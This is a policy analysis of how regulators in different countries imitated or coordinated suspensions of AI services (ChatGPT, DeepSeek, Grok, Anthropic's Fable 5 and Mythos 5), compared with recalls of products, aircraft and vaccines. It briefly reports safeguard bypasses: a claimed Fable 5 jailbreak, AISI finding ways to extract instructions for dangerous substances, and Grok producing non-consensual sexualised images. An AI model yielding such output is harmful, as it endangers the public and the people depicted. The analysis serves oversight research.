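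South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, said it had been monitoring DeepSeek since its launch, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025), so the regulator's interest did not begin with the Italian order. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, the PIPC can order a company that breaks the law to stop, or to temporarily suspend its processing of personal data. It can also impose a penalty of up to 3% of turnover.

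Apostol reports in *DeepSeek Apps Suspended in South Korea* that DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February after South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) recommended, without issuing an order, that it address its shortcomings under the Personal Information Protection Act. The website stayed open and people who already had the app could keep using it, so the suspension was closer to a withdrawal than a recall.

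In April the PIPC concluded that DeepSeek had sent users' information and prompts to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent, according to a Reuters report republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a 72-day suspension. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean, but had accepted only part of the regulator's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

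In May, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop its unlawful transfers of data to China or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a hosting service about such content. The service must then assess the notice promptly, and if it leaves up something clearly illegal, it may lose its protection from liability.

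DeepSeek had no EU office where a regulator could enforce an order, a problem the Garante had also faced. Apple and Google do have EU offices, so notifying them was a clever response. But the notice only asked the app stores to make their own assessment, so it was much weaker than a ban.

The three privacy regulators' reasons overlapped at most partly. The Garante objected mainly to DeepSeek's failure to answer its questions, the PIPC to transfers without consent, and Kamp to transfers to China in particular. If the later regulators had taken their reasoning from the Italian order, their cases would probably look more like it. It seems likelier that all three were worried by the rapid rise of a Chinese app with thin privacy documents. The Italian order may still have made a halt seem a more normal response. None of these measures affected people who had downloaded the model's weights.

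### Grok in January 2026

In the Grok case, several authorities were already acting before any country blocked the chatbot. India's IT ministry sent X a notice on 2 January about obscene images, ordering it to remove them and to report back within 72 hours, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect British users. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and it extended that order to the end of 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026).

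Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Malaysia followed a day later. Marketing-Interactive reported that Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards, and that it cited "repeated misuse" of Grok. The regulator described the restriction as a preventive measure while legal proceedings continued.

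Malaysia was already in dispute with the companies before Indonesia blocked Grok. Within a day of Indonesia's block, Malaysia moved from sending notices to imposing its own, and it no longer had to be the first country to do so. It seems plausible that Malaysia copied Indonesia, but nobody has published the internal documents that could settle the question. The Philippines blocked Grok a few days after Malaysia did.

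The link to Ofcom is weaker. Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January, the first working day after its deadline for X expired, so it had probably planned to decide around then regardless of what happened in Jakarta. By early February, California, Brazil, Canada, Japan and Australia were also demanding answers or investigating. On 3 February, prosecutors in Paris searched X's office there as part of a wider criminal investigation.

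Public outrage gave these authorities the same reason to act, but their laws led to different results. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, assessed the images of adults under its scheme for image-based abuse. It found that the images of children it had reviewed did not meet the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. A regulator elsewhere would have to check its own legal definition before adopting or rejecting that conclusion.

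Pressure on xAI from one government did not guarantee the same change to Grok for users elsewhere. xAI first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced limits on image editing and a geoblock to stop users in "jurisdictions where it's illegal" from making pictures of scantily dressed people. It did not name those jurisdictions, so a regulator could find out whether the block covered its country only by asking xAI or testing Grok. A country without a suitable law might get no protection.

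### Blocking powers in Indonesia, Britain and China

Indonesia acted quickly because its communications ministry can have internet providers block a service without going to court. Its main instrument, Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, forbids private online services used in Indonesia, including foreign ones, from carrying or facilitating prohibited content. The ministry can demand removal within 24 hours, or within four hours in urgent cases such as child pornography, and block a service that does not comply. Indonesia also has a strict anti-pornography law.

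Blocking a service also cuts off its legitimate users. In July 2022 the ministry used this power to block PayPal and the games shop Steam, among others, because they had not registered. The Grok block cut off people who only wanted help with a letter. But that block took effect at once, and the ministry did not have to show that the company had failed to manage its risks properly.

Ofcom has to show that before it can impose a fine. The Online Safety Act caps fines at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom can also ask a court to block the service, but says it is unlikely to do this routinely. In February and March 2026, it used its own accounts and devices to test how X and Grok behaved, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). That gave it evidence it would not have got from X's replies.

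By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the regulator had narrowed the investigation to illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children, without deciding whether X had broken the law. The age-check problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation.

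This is a reasonable way to investigate a large company, but it could not have stopped the images in January. X's own changes stopped some of them, but not all. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported that Reuters later found Grok still producing sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. If a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can order it to correct the problem, or to suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration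 of China can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

China relies less on emergency action than Indonesia because it checks many services earlier. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not cover research or internal use of AI that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not help much with an agent that escaped from an internal test. They also deal with service inside China, so a suspension of DeepSeek's chatbot under them would not in itself apply to users abroad, unlike the US letter to Anthropic.

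### Allied reactions to the halt of Fable 5

Foreign regulators did not need to copy the American order of June 2026, because Anthropic had already switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their countries. They also could not reverse the shutdown. European and Canadian authorities can restrict what a company supplies, but they had no power to make Anthropic supply a model in violation of US law.

Other regulators also had little information to act on. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure claimed on X on 10 June to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, so regulators everywhere had at least a public warning two days before the order. None is known to have acted against the model in that time.

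In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a peer said Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models before their launch, including one that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not promise such a power, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses before release. If it did not, Britain may have known about them but had no quick way to act.

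Allied leaders mostly complained about losing access. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

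Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but warned against relying on too few providers (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told G7 leaders that the US order was a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but called the American reaction in some respects "strictly nationalist". The leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models (*US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances*, 2026, an Al Jazeera article republished in Grenada Chronicle).

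The order created political pressure abroad, mostly for independence from American AI. French politicians called for more support for Mistral, the French developer. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, was one of the few Europeans who welcomed the models' absence. She argued that Europe was better off without them because of their cybersecurity risks and weak safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

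AI Frontiers described the immediate harm to Europe as limited because GPT-5.5, which was comparable to Fable 5, remained available. That seems right for most businesses, but it is less convincing for people defending computer networks, who had few substitutes for the tool they lost.

The American government's action spread within the United States to another company, OpenAI. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

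### What regulators copied, and how fast

Regulators were much readier to copy an investigation than a block. After Italy's order against ChatGPT, Canada and Spain opened investigations within two weeks, but no other regulator blocked it. After Indonesia blocked Grok, two neighbours did the same, while Britain and the EU kept to investigations they had already been working towards. An investigation commits a regulator to very little, whereas a block exposes it to complaints from users and perhaps a court challenge.

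A shared law was neither necessary nor sufficient for regulators to take the same action. Other EU data-protection authorities had the same statute as the Garante but left ChatGPT running. Indonesia and Malaysia had separate laws but blocked Grok within a day of each other. Both had a regulator that was able and willing to block a website quickly. A dangerous model might therefore be blocked first in countries with simple blocking powers, which may not be the countries that understand the danger best.

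None of the four cases shows a regulator repeating another's technical tests and then halting a model because of the results. Privacy breaches and sexual images are easy to recognise, so regulators could judge them from documents or from what was already on X. A model's ability to attack computer networks is harder to check. If only one government has tested it, others have to trust that government or wait. The US order made checking even harder because it also covered foreign governments' testers. Chatham House argues that restricting allied safety institutes' access weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis.

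### Who decided when access returned

Regulators do not appear to have coordinated the lifting of any of these suspensions. Italy set its own conditions for ChatGPT, and South Korea its own for DeepSeek. Three neighbouring countries had blocked Grok for much the same reason, so agreeing on common terms would have been fairly simple, but they acted separately. Malaysia restored access in January after X added safety measures. The Philippines agreed to restore it after the developer promised to remove its image-manipulation tools, according to The Herald. Indonesia lifted its block conditionally in early February and reserved the right to reimpose it.

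When regulators decide separately, one stubborn regulator can't keep a harmless service offline everywhere. But the provider can satisfy the least demanding country first and then tell the others that a fellow regulator is content. A joint test of Grok before the blocks ended might have caught the failures that Reuters found afterwards, and it would have been cheaper than three separate tests.

Allies tried to influence the American decision on Fable 5 and mostly failed. The British government asked for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. EU officials also had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). In the Lords, a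 peer asked whether Britain had obtained any assurance that the controls would end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The minister said the government was in touch with Washington but would not discuss American export decisions.

As the controls eased, only American organisations were allowed to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, Chatham House noted, while Fable 5 returned to users everywhere on 1 July. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos early in June, days before the order. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use and AISI had not tested before its release.

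## What recalls of products, aircraft and vaccines show

Regulators of toys, aircraft and medicines have reacted to one another's emergency decisions for decades. They have common forms, deadlines and test methods, which AI regulators lack, but they still disagree in a crisis. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and the pause in use of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine in 2021 each spread to more than a dozen countries within about a week. The grounding looks clearly right in hindsight, but people still argue about the vaccine pause.

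### How a product alert crosses the EU

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026), a national authority that acts against a product posing a serious risk has four working days to report the measure through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. The European Commission then has four working days to check the notice and send it to the other member states. If a Finnish authority ordered shops on a Monday to stop selling a phone charger that catches fire, a regulator in Lisbon might not hear until Thursday of the following week. In an urgent case, the authority can send a notice earlier, while still planning the measure.

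The European Commission's four days start only when the notice is complete. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) lists what authorities must include, such as an explanation of how the defect leads to the risk, any test reports, the batch or serial number if available, and what is known about the supply chain. An authority that lacks some of this information can still send the notice, but must explain what is missing and supply it later.

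Once one authority has found a product dangerous under the regulation, authorities in the other member states must presume it is dangerous, so they can act without repeating the Finnish tests. They must report any follow-up measure within four working days of taking it. An authority that finds the charger on its market but leaves it on sale has to explain why. If two authorities disagree about the risk, either country can ask the Commission for an opinion, which both must take into account.

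These deadlines apply to the paperwork, but the regulation sets no fixed deadline for Lisbon to look for the charger, so a country with few inspectors could take weeks and still comply. When only an EU-wide measure would work, the Commission can ban or suspend a product itself, with immediate effect in the most urgent cases. Such a ban normally also stops companies from exporting the product from the EU.

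Authorities sent 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate in 2025, 13% more than in 2024 and the most since the system began in 2003 (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). Over half concerned cosmetics and toys. Agence Europe's *2025, a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU* (2026) reports 5,794 follow-up measures, little more than one per alert. That figure doesn't show how many countries ignored an alert, because many of the products were probably on sale in only a few countries.

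The regulation also requires companies to directly notify every affected buyer they can identify, and online marketplaces to do the same for products sold through their sites. A recall notice must not use words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or mention that nobody has reported an accident, because such wording could make people take the danger less seriously.

### A joint recall by three countries

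The United States, Canada and Mexico have no common product-safety law and no equivalent of the Commission. Nevertheless, Health Canada, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and Mexico's consumer-protection agency, Profeco, jointly announced a recall of Fisher-Price Snuga swings on 10 October 2024, after five babies had died in them (Windsor News Today, *Fisher-Price baby swings recalled following five deaths*, 2024).

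Fisher-Price sold about 2.1 million of its recalled Snuga infant swings in the United States, 99,000 in Canada and only 500 in Mexico, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Recalls More than 2 Million Snuga Infant Swings* (2024). The headrest and a padded insert could suffocate a baby who slept in the swing. Fisher-Price told parents to cut off the headrest, take out the insert and destroy both, and offered them $25. A Health Canada spokesperson confirmed to Global News that none of the five reported deaths had occurred in Canada (*Fisher-Price Snuga Swings recalled after reports of 5 infant deaths*), so Canadian parents got the warning because of deaths elsewhere.

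The three agencies had prepared for this by agreeing in 2011 to cooperate "notwithstanding our different national systems", while accepting that one of them might lack authority on some issues (CPSC, 2011). Health Canada's *A guide for voluntary recall of consumer products or cosmetics in Canada* now includes instructions for joint recalls with each of the other two countries and a ready-made notice for joint recalls with the CPSC, though each agency still acts under its own law.

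This is encouraging for AI regulators, who also work under different laws. But the case moved slowly and the company cooperated. The deaths occurred between 2012 and 2022, and the recall came about two years after the last one. Nobody had to reach agreement on a disputed risk within days.

### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

In aviation, the agreed authority to turn to first is the "state of design", the country whose regulator certified the aircraft's design. Regulators elsewhere usually rely on its findings, though each can close its own airspace. For the 737 MAX, the state of design was the United States, acting through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

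A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure but did not ground the aircraft. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds its 737 MAX fleet, and Indonesia follows about nine hours later |
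| 12 March 2019 | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and others suspend flights, while the FAA repeats that the aircraft is safe |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada and then the United States ground it |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts its order |
| 27 January 2021 | The EU's regulator approves the aircraft's return |
| 13 January 2023 | A Chinese airline carries passengers on a 737 MAX again |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acted before it knew what had caused the second 737 MAX crash. It justified its order to foreign airlines, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), on the grounds that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events". EASA skipped its full consultation and described the order as an interim action. A second order covered aircraft in Europe.

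The FAA wanted evidence of a link between the two crashes before it grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA (2020) says it received more flight-tracking data on 11 March and analysed it until the early hours of 13 March. That day, wreckage from the crash site also indicated that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the Lion Air crash. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX. Boeing (2019) recommended suspending all 371 of the aircraft worldwide but said it still had full confidence in their safety.

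FAA officials were frustrated that foreign authorities had grounded the aircraft before they had data linking the accidents, according to a 2023 inspector general's report covered by Shepardson for Reuters. But the same report also said, according to KTVZ, that an FAA engineer had drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the agency's own standard. Because the analysis was unfinished, officials had some reason to be cautious about using it, but they had less reason to keep telling the public that the aircraft was safe.

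The regulators that first grounded the Boeing 737 MAX were right that it was unsafe. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down. The regulators also had good reason not to wait for the FAA, which had certified the design and would be admitting a mistake by grounding the aircraft.

Regulators took much longer to return the Boeing 737 MAX to service than to ground it. More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review, and experts from nine foreign authorities joined a panel that examined the original certification. Boeing gave every authority the same data, but EASA still made its own assessment. Its director, Patrick Ky, said in an EASA statement that the agency had "left no stone unturned", and it approved the return ten weeks after the FAA did.

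National regulators in Europe relied on a shared review of the 737 MAX. Ireland's regulator took part in it and lifted its restrictions along with EASA, according to the IAA (2021). China took almost two years longer. In that time its regulator certified the C919, a Chinese rival to the 737 MAX, according to *Boeing's long road to the 737 MAX's return in China* (Freed, 2023). This does not prove a commercial motive, but outsiders find it hard to separate safety from trade when one country keeps a product off its market for so long after others have cleared it.

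### The AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021

Unlike EASA, the EU's medicines regulator opposed a suspension, but national governments overrode it. On 7 March 2021 Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's vaccine after two recipients developed clotting disorders and one of them died. Denmark, Norway and Iceland paused all use of the vaccine on 11 March. Ireland and the Netherlands followed on 14 March, Germany, France, Italy and Spain on 15 March, and Sweden on 16 March.

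The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had said on 11 March that countries could continue vaccinating while it investigated. On 18 March its safety committee concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, although it could not rule out a link with some very rare clots. By then about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and the EMA had reviewed 25 cases of the two unusual clotting conditions that worried it most. Germany, France and Italy started using the vaccine again on 19 March.

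Some countries clearly paused because others had. Nicola Magrini, who headed Italy's medicines agency, told *La Repubblica* that Italy had suspended the vaccine because Germany, France and other countries had done so, and called the choice "a political one". A government that kept vaccinating would have had to explain why its neighbours were wrong, and take the blame if anyone died.

The doctors who raised the alarm had nevertheless found a real side effect. On 7 April the EMA listed unusual blood clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect of the vaccine. Several countries then restricted it to older people, who were at greater risk from Covid-19 and seemed less likely to get the clots. On 14 April Denmark stopped using it altogether.

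In polls that YouGov published on 22 March, 61% of people in France and 55% in Germany considered the vaccine unsafe, up from February. In Britain, which had not paused it, 77% still considered it safe, almost the same as before. The comparison suggests that the pauses reduced confidence, but it can't separate their effect from that of the news about clots, and the French already had doubts about the vaccine.

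The damage did not necessarily spread to other vaccines. Sønderskov, Dinesen and Østergaard surveyed people in Denmark before and after the pause and found that willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19 remained steady (*Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine*, 2021). Danes may have seen the pause as a sign that their authorities took side effects seriously.

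EASA and the Danish health authority both acted on a suspicion. The aviation decision was easier because airlines could put passengers on other aircraft, whereas many Europeans in March 2021 had no other vaccine available and infections were rising. An authority deciding whether to suspend an AI model should therefore ask early what the model's users would do without it. Most businesses that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could switch to something else, but the network defenders who lost Mythos 5 had few alternatives.

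### Two software cases from the road

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, with immediate effect. The DMV said the vehicles were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

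The dispute about Cruise's honesty concerned a video. The DMV said Cruise first showed it footage that ended before the dragging, and that it received the full recording only on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play it to officials over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. Either way, the regulator lacked clear information about the dragging, the most important fact, for eleven days because the company held the evidence.

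The DMV's order applied only in California and still let Cruise test cars with a safety driver. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars throughout the United States, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise itself extended the effects of a local order to other places, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's opt-out form in 2023. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

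California's DMV could act quickly partly because Cruise needed a permit to operate. The Garante and the US Commerce Department, by contrast, had to look for a power in older laws that might apply.

Tesla's recall of December 2023 shows the advantage of repairing a product remotely. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had concluded that Tesla's Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. It sent the vehicles new software with more warnings, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

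Getting to that point took 28 months from the start of NHTSA's investigation. The repair was then sent quickly, but in April 2024, after 20 crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it worked. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. If a provider offers to fix a dangerous model with an update, a regulator should test the update before treating the problem as solved, and again after customers have used it for a while.

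### Evidence and the authority that acts first

| | Consumer products | Aircraft | Vaccines | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual evidence of danger | Laboratory tests and accident reports | Flight data, wreckage and certification rules | Cases of illness compared with the expected rate | Jailbreaks and capability tests, with no agreed threshold |
| Identification | Batch or serial number | A registration for each aircraft | Batch number | Version name, which people can change on an open-weight copy |
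| Usual first authority across borders | None worldwide, but in the EU any national authority can start the process | State of design | EMA, for vaccines authorised across the EU | None |

The Safety Gate notice is probably the most useful thing for AI regulators to copy. A form that required a description of the risk, test results and the exact model version would have answered many of the questions foreign governments had about Fable 5 in June 2026. A notice about a jailbreak would need more secrecy than one about a charger, because attackers could use the test report as instructions. Safety Gate already lets authorities mark parts of a notice confidential.

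The EU's presumption of danger is harder to apply to AI models. A Portuguese official can trust a Finnish test of a charger because both countries apply the same safety requirements and similar methods. Countries have no such shared requirements or methods for judging a model's ability to attack computer networks. Anthropic and the US government looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it mattered. If other countries had to presume the first authority was right, they would adopt its threshold for danger as well as its test result.

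It would help to agree on which authority acts first, because somebody has to collect the evidence and tell everyone else. For most leading models, that would be the provider's home government, which can reach the company's staff, logs and servers. The 737 MAX case is a good reason not to make other countries wait for the home government to act. That government may want to protect a national champion or, as critics suspected in June 2026, punish a company it dislikes. Aviation's compromise seems sensible. The country responsible for the aircraft's design leads the technical work, everyone receives the same data, and each country keeps control of its own airspace.

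### Tracing copies and paying for harm

Batch numbers let Austria withdraw part of its vaccine supply before anyone considered stopping the whole programme. A provider of a hosted model can be even more precise, because it knows which version answered each request and has contact details for its direct customers. But it may not know who is using the model through a reseller. A rule like the one product law applies to marketplaces could partly solve this by requiring the reseller to warn those customers.

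Even recalls of physical products fail to reach some people. In April 2026 the CPSC (2026) repeated its 2025 recall of Casely power banks after someone died following the first one. But the number of dangerous power banks stops growing once shops stop selling them, whereas people can keep copying an open-weight model after its developer withdraws it. Boeing could also count its 371 aircraft, but nobody can count the copies of a downloaded model.

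Liability affects how hard a company resists a recall. EU product law makes the company pay for a recall, normally by offering buyers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge over the 737 MAX, most of it as compensation to its airline customers. A company that expects such costs has a reason to find faults early, but also to deny them once the product is on sale.

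The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Courts must consider any recall or other safety intervention by an authority when deciding whether a product was defective. A provider might therefore fight even a short suspension for fear that it would help people sue. EU governments handled a similar problem differently in vaccine contracts. They agreed to cover some of AstraZeneca's liability because they wanted the vaccine quickly, which moved part of the cost to taxpayers.

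### The speed of harm and repair

A delay of eight working days is tolerable for a baby swing that causes five deaths in ten years, but far too long for a jailbreak posted online, which thousands of people could use the same afternoon. The aviation timetable is closer to what a dangerous model would require, but aviation regulators still took one to three days to act after a crash that everyone knew about. AI regulators may have no such visible event to alert them.

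AI providers can repair their products much faster than aircraft makers can. Boeing needed 20 months to get the 737 MAX back into service in the United States, while Anthropic trained a new classifier and restored Fable 5 in less than three weeks. A fast repair reduces the harm from a mistaken suspension, which is a reason to act earlier. But it also leaves less time to check the fix. The FAA tested Boeing's changes in simulators and in flight, and published its proposals for comment. A two-week review of a model can't be as thorough, and foreign regulators would have little chance to do their own reviews.

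### When the hazard is a capability

Boeing's repair to the software that mistakenly pushed its aircraft's nose down took nothing useful away from airlines. But many customers pay for an AI model's skill at finding software flaws, and the same answer can help one person repair a program and another attack it. Engineers can, at least in principle, remove a defect completely, but suppressing a capability makes the model worse for its legitimate users, as Anthropic's new classifier did.

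An AI capability is also rarely confined to one product. The earlier version of the 737 did not have MCAS, so airlines could keep flying it safely. But if Anthropic was right, Fable 5's customers could switch to other models with much the same skill, and recalling one model would protect few people.

EU product law can deal with this more easily than the US order did. The Commission's emergency power under the General Product Safety Regulation extends to a "category or group of products", and an authority that finds one dangerous product can ask its manufacturer about other products with the same components. Similar powers for AI could cover every model above a given level of hacking ability. This would be fairer to the first company whose model is found to be dangerous. However, regulators would need an agreed way to measure hacking ability, and a mistaken order would take many models offline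 at once.

The vaccine may be a better precedent than the aircraft. Its benefits and side effects came from the same injection, so regulators could not ask AstraZeneca to remove the fault. They weighed the benefits against the side effects and restricted the vaccine to the people likely to gain most. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos 5 to vetted defenders followed much the same reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because vaccine recipients bore most of the risk themselves, whereas a hacker with a powerful model will mostly harm people who never used it.

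## Whether existing cooperation could cope with a fast-moving danger

Governments have no alert system for dangerous AI models comparable to Safety Gate. An official who learned that a public model could help amateurs attack hospitals would have to choose among several networks, most of which exist to compare research or respond to computer attacks. If the provider hosted the model and cooperated, a few telephone calls might be enough. Calls would help much less if the provider or its government disputed the danger, or if anyone could download the model.

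### Channels for a warning

The government bodies that test AI models have had their own network since 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not among its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

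The network works on how to test models. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping logs. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold sensitive details, such as how a jailbreak works. That makes sense for publication, but in an emergency another government would need those details, and the network doesn't appear to have a procedure for sending them.

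Pairs of governments can share secrets more easily. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to have their institutes test models together and exchange information about the risks. Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

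Testers' access to models limits how useful these agreements can be. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says that the government has yet to settle what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

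Cybersecurity teams are better prepared for a weekend emergency, because EU law requires each member state's computer security incident response team to have enough staff to be available at all times. The teams exchange warnings through an EU network, often with labels showing how widely recipients may share them. On 10 and 11 June 2026, about 5,000 experts practised responding to attacks on Europe's railways and ports, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* (2026). The exercise ended the day before the US letter to Anthropic. Responding to an attack is a different problem from deciding whether to switch off a model that makes attacks easier.

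The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a network of police and justice contacts available at all hours. One country can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. In an AI emergency, such a request could save the logs showing who used a jailbreak, but the contacts can't stop the model. China and Russia are not parties to the convention.

*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports on a meeting of G7 digital ministers on 20 October. The chair's statement listed four existing groups, which cover digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. It mentioned a high-level group to connect them if a serious and fast-moving problem with a frontier model arose, but only as an option. So an official with an urgent warning would first have to guess which of the four groups to contact.

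The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes voluntary reports from AI developers on its website and runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news stories. One AI-generated entry in the monitor, *US Regulators Warn Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Risks from Anthropic Model* (2026), named Janet Yellen as Treasury Secretary, though she had left office in January 2025, and misnamed the model "Claude Mitos". The monitor may help researchers study trends, but nobody should rely on it for emergency warnings.

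| Channel | Can it share secret evidence? | Does it work around the clock? | Can it trigger a binding act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of AI testing bodies | No known procedure | No known duty desk | No |
| Agreements between two testing bodies | Yes, if both governments allow it | No known duty desk | No |
| EU cybersecurity response teams | Yes, with limits on further sharing | Yes | No, though national authorities can use their own powers |
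| Budapest Convention contacts | Yes, for criminal investigations | Yes | Yes, to preserve data |
| G7 groups | Yes, between officials who trust one another | No known duty desk | No |
| OECD | No, it mostly publishes | No | No |

### How authorities coordinated over Mythos in April 2026

Financial authorities had to improvise when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, in April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It shared the model with about 40 companies so they could find and fix weaknesses, but did not release it to the public.

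Officials were quick to call in the banks. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks, several of whom were already in Washington for another meeting. The Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks three days later. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), a White House adviser said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release until officials had "figured everything out".

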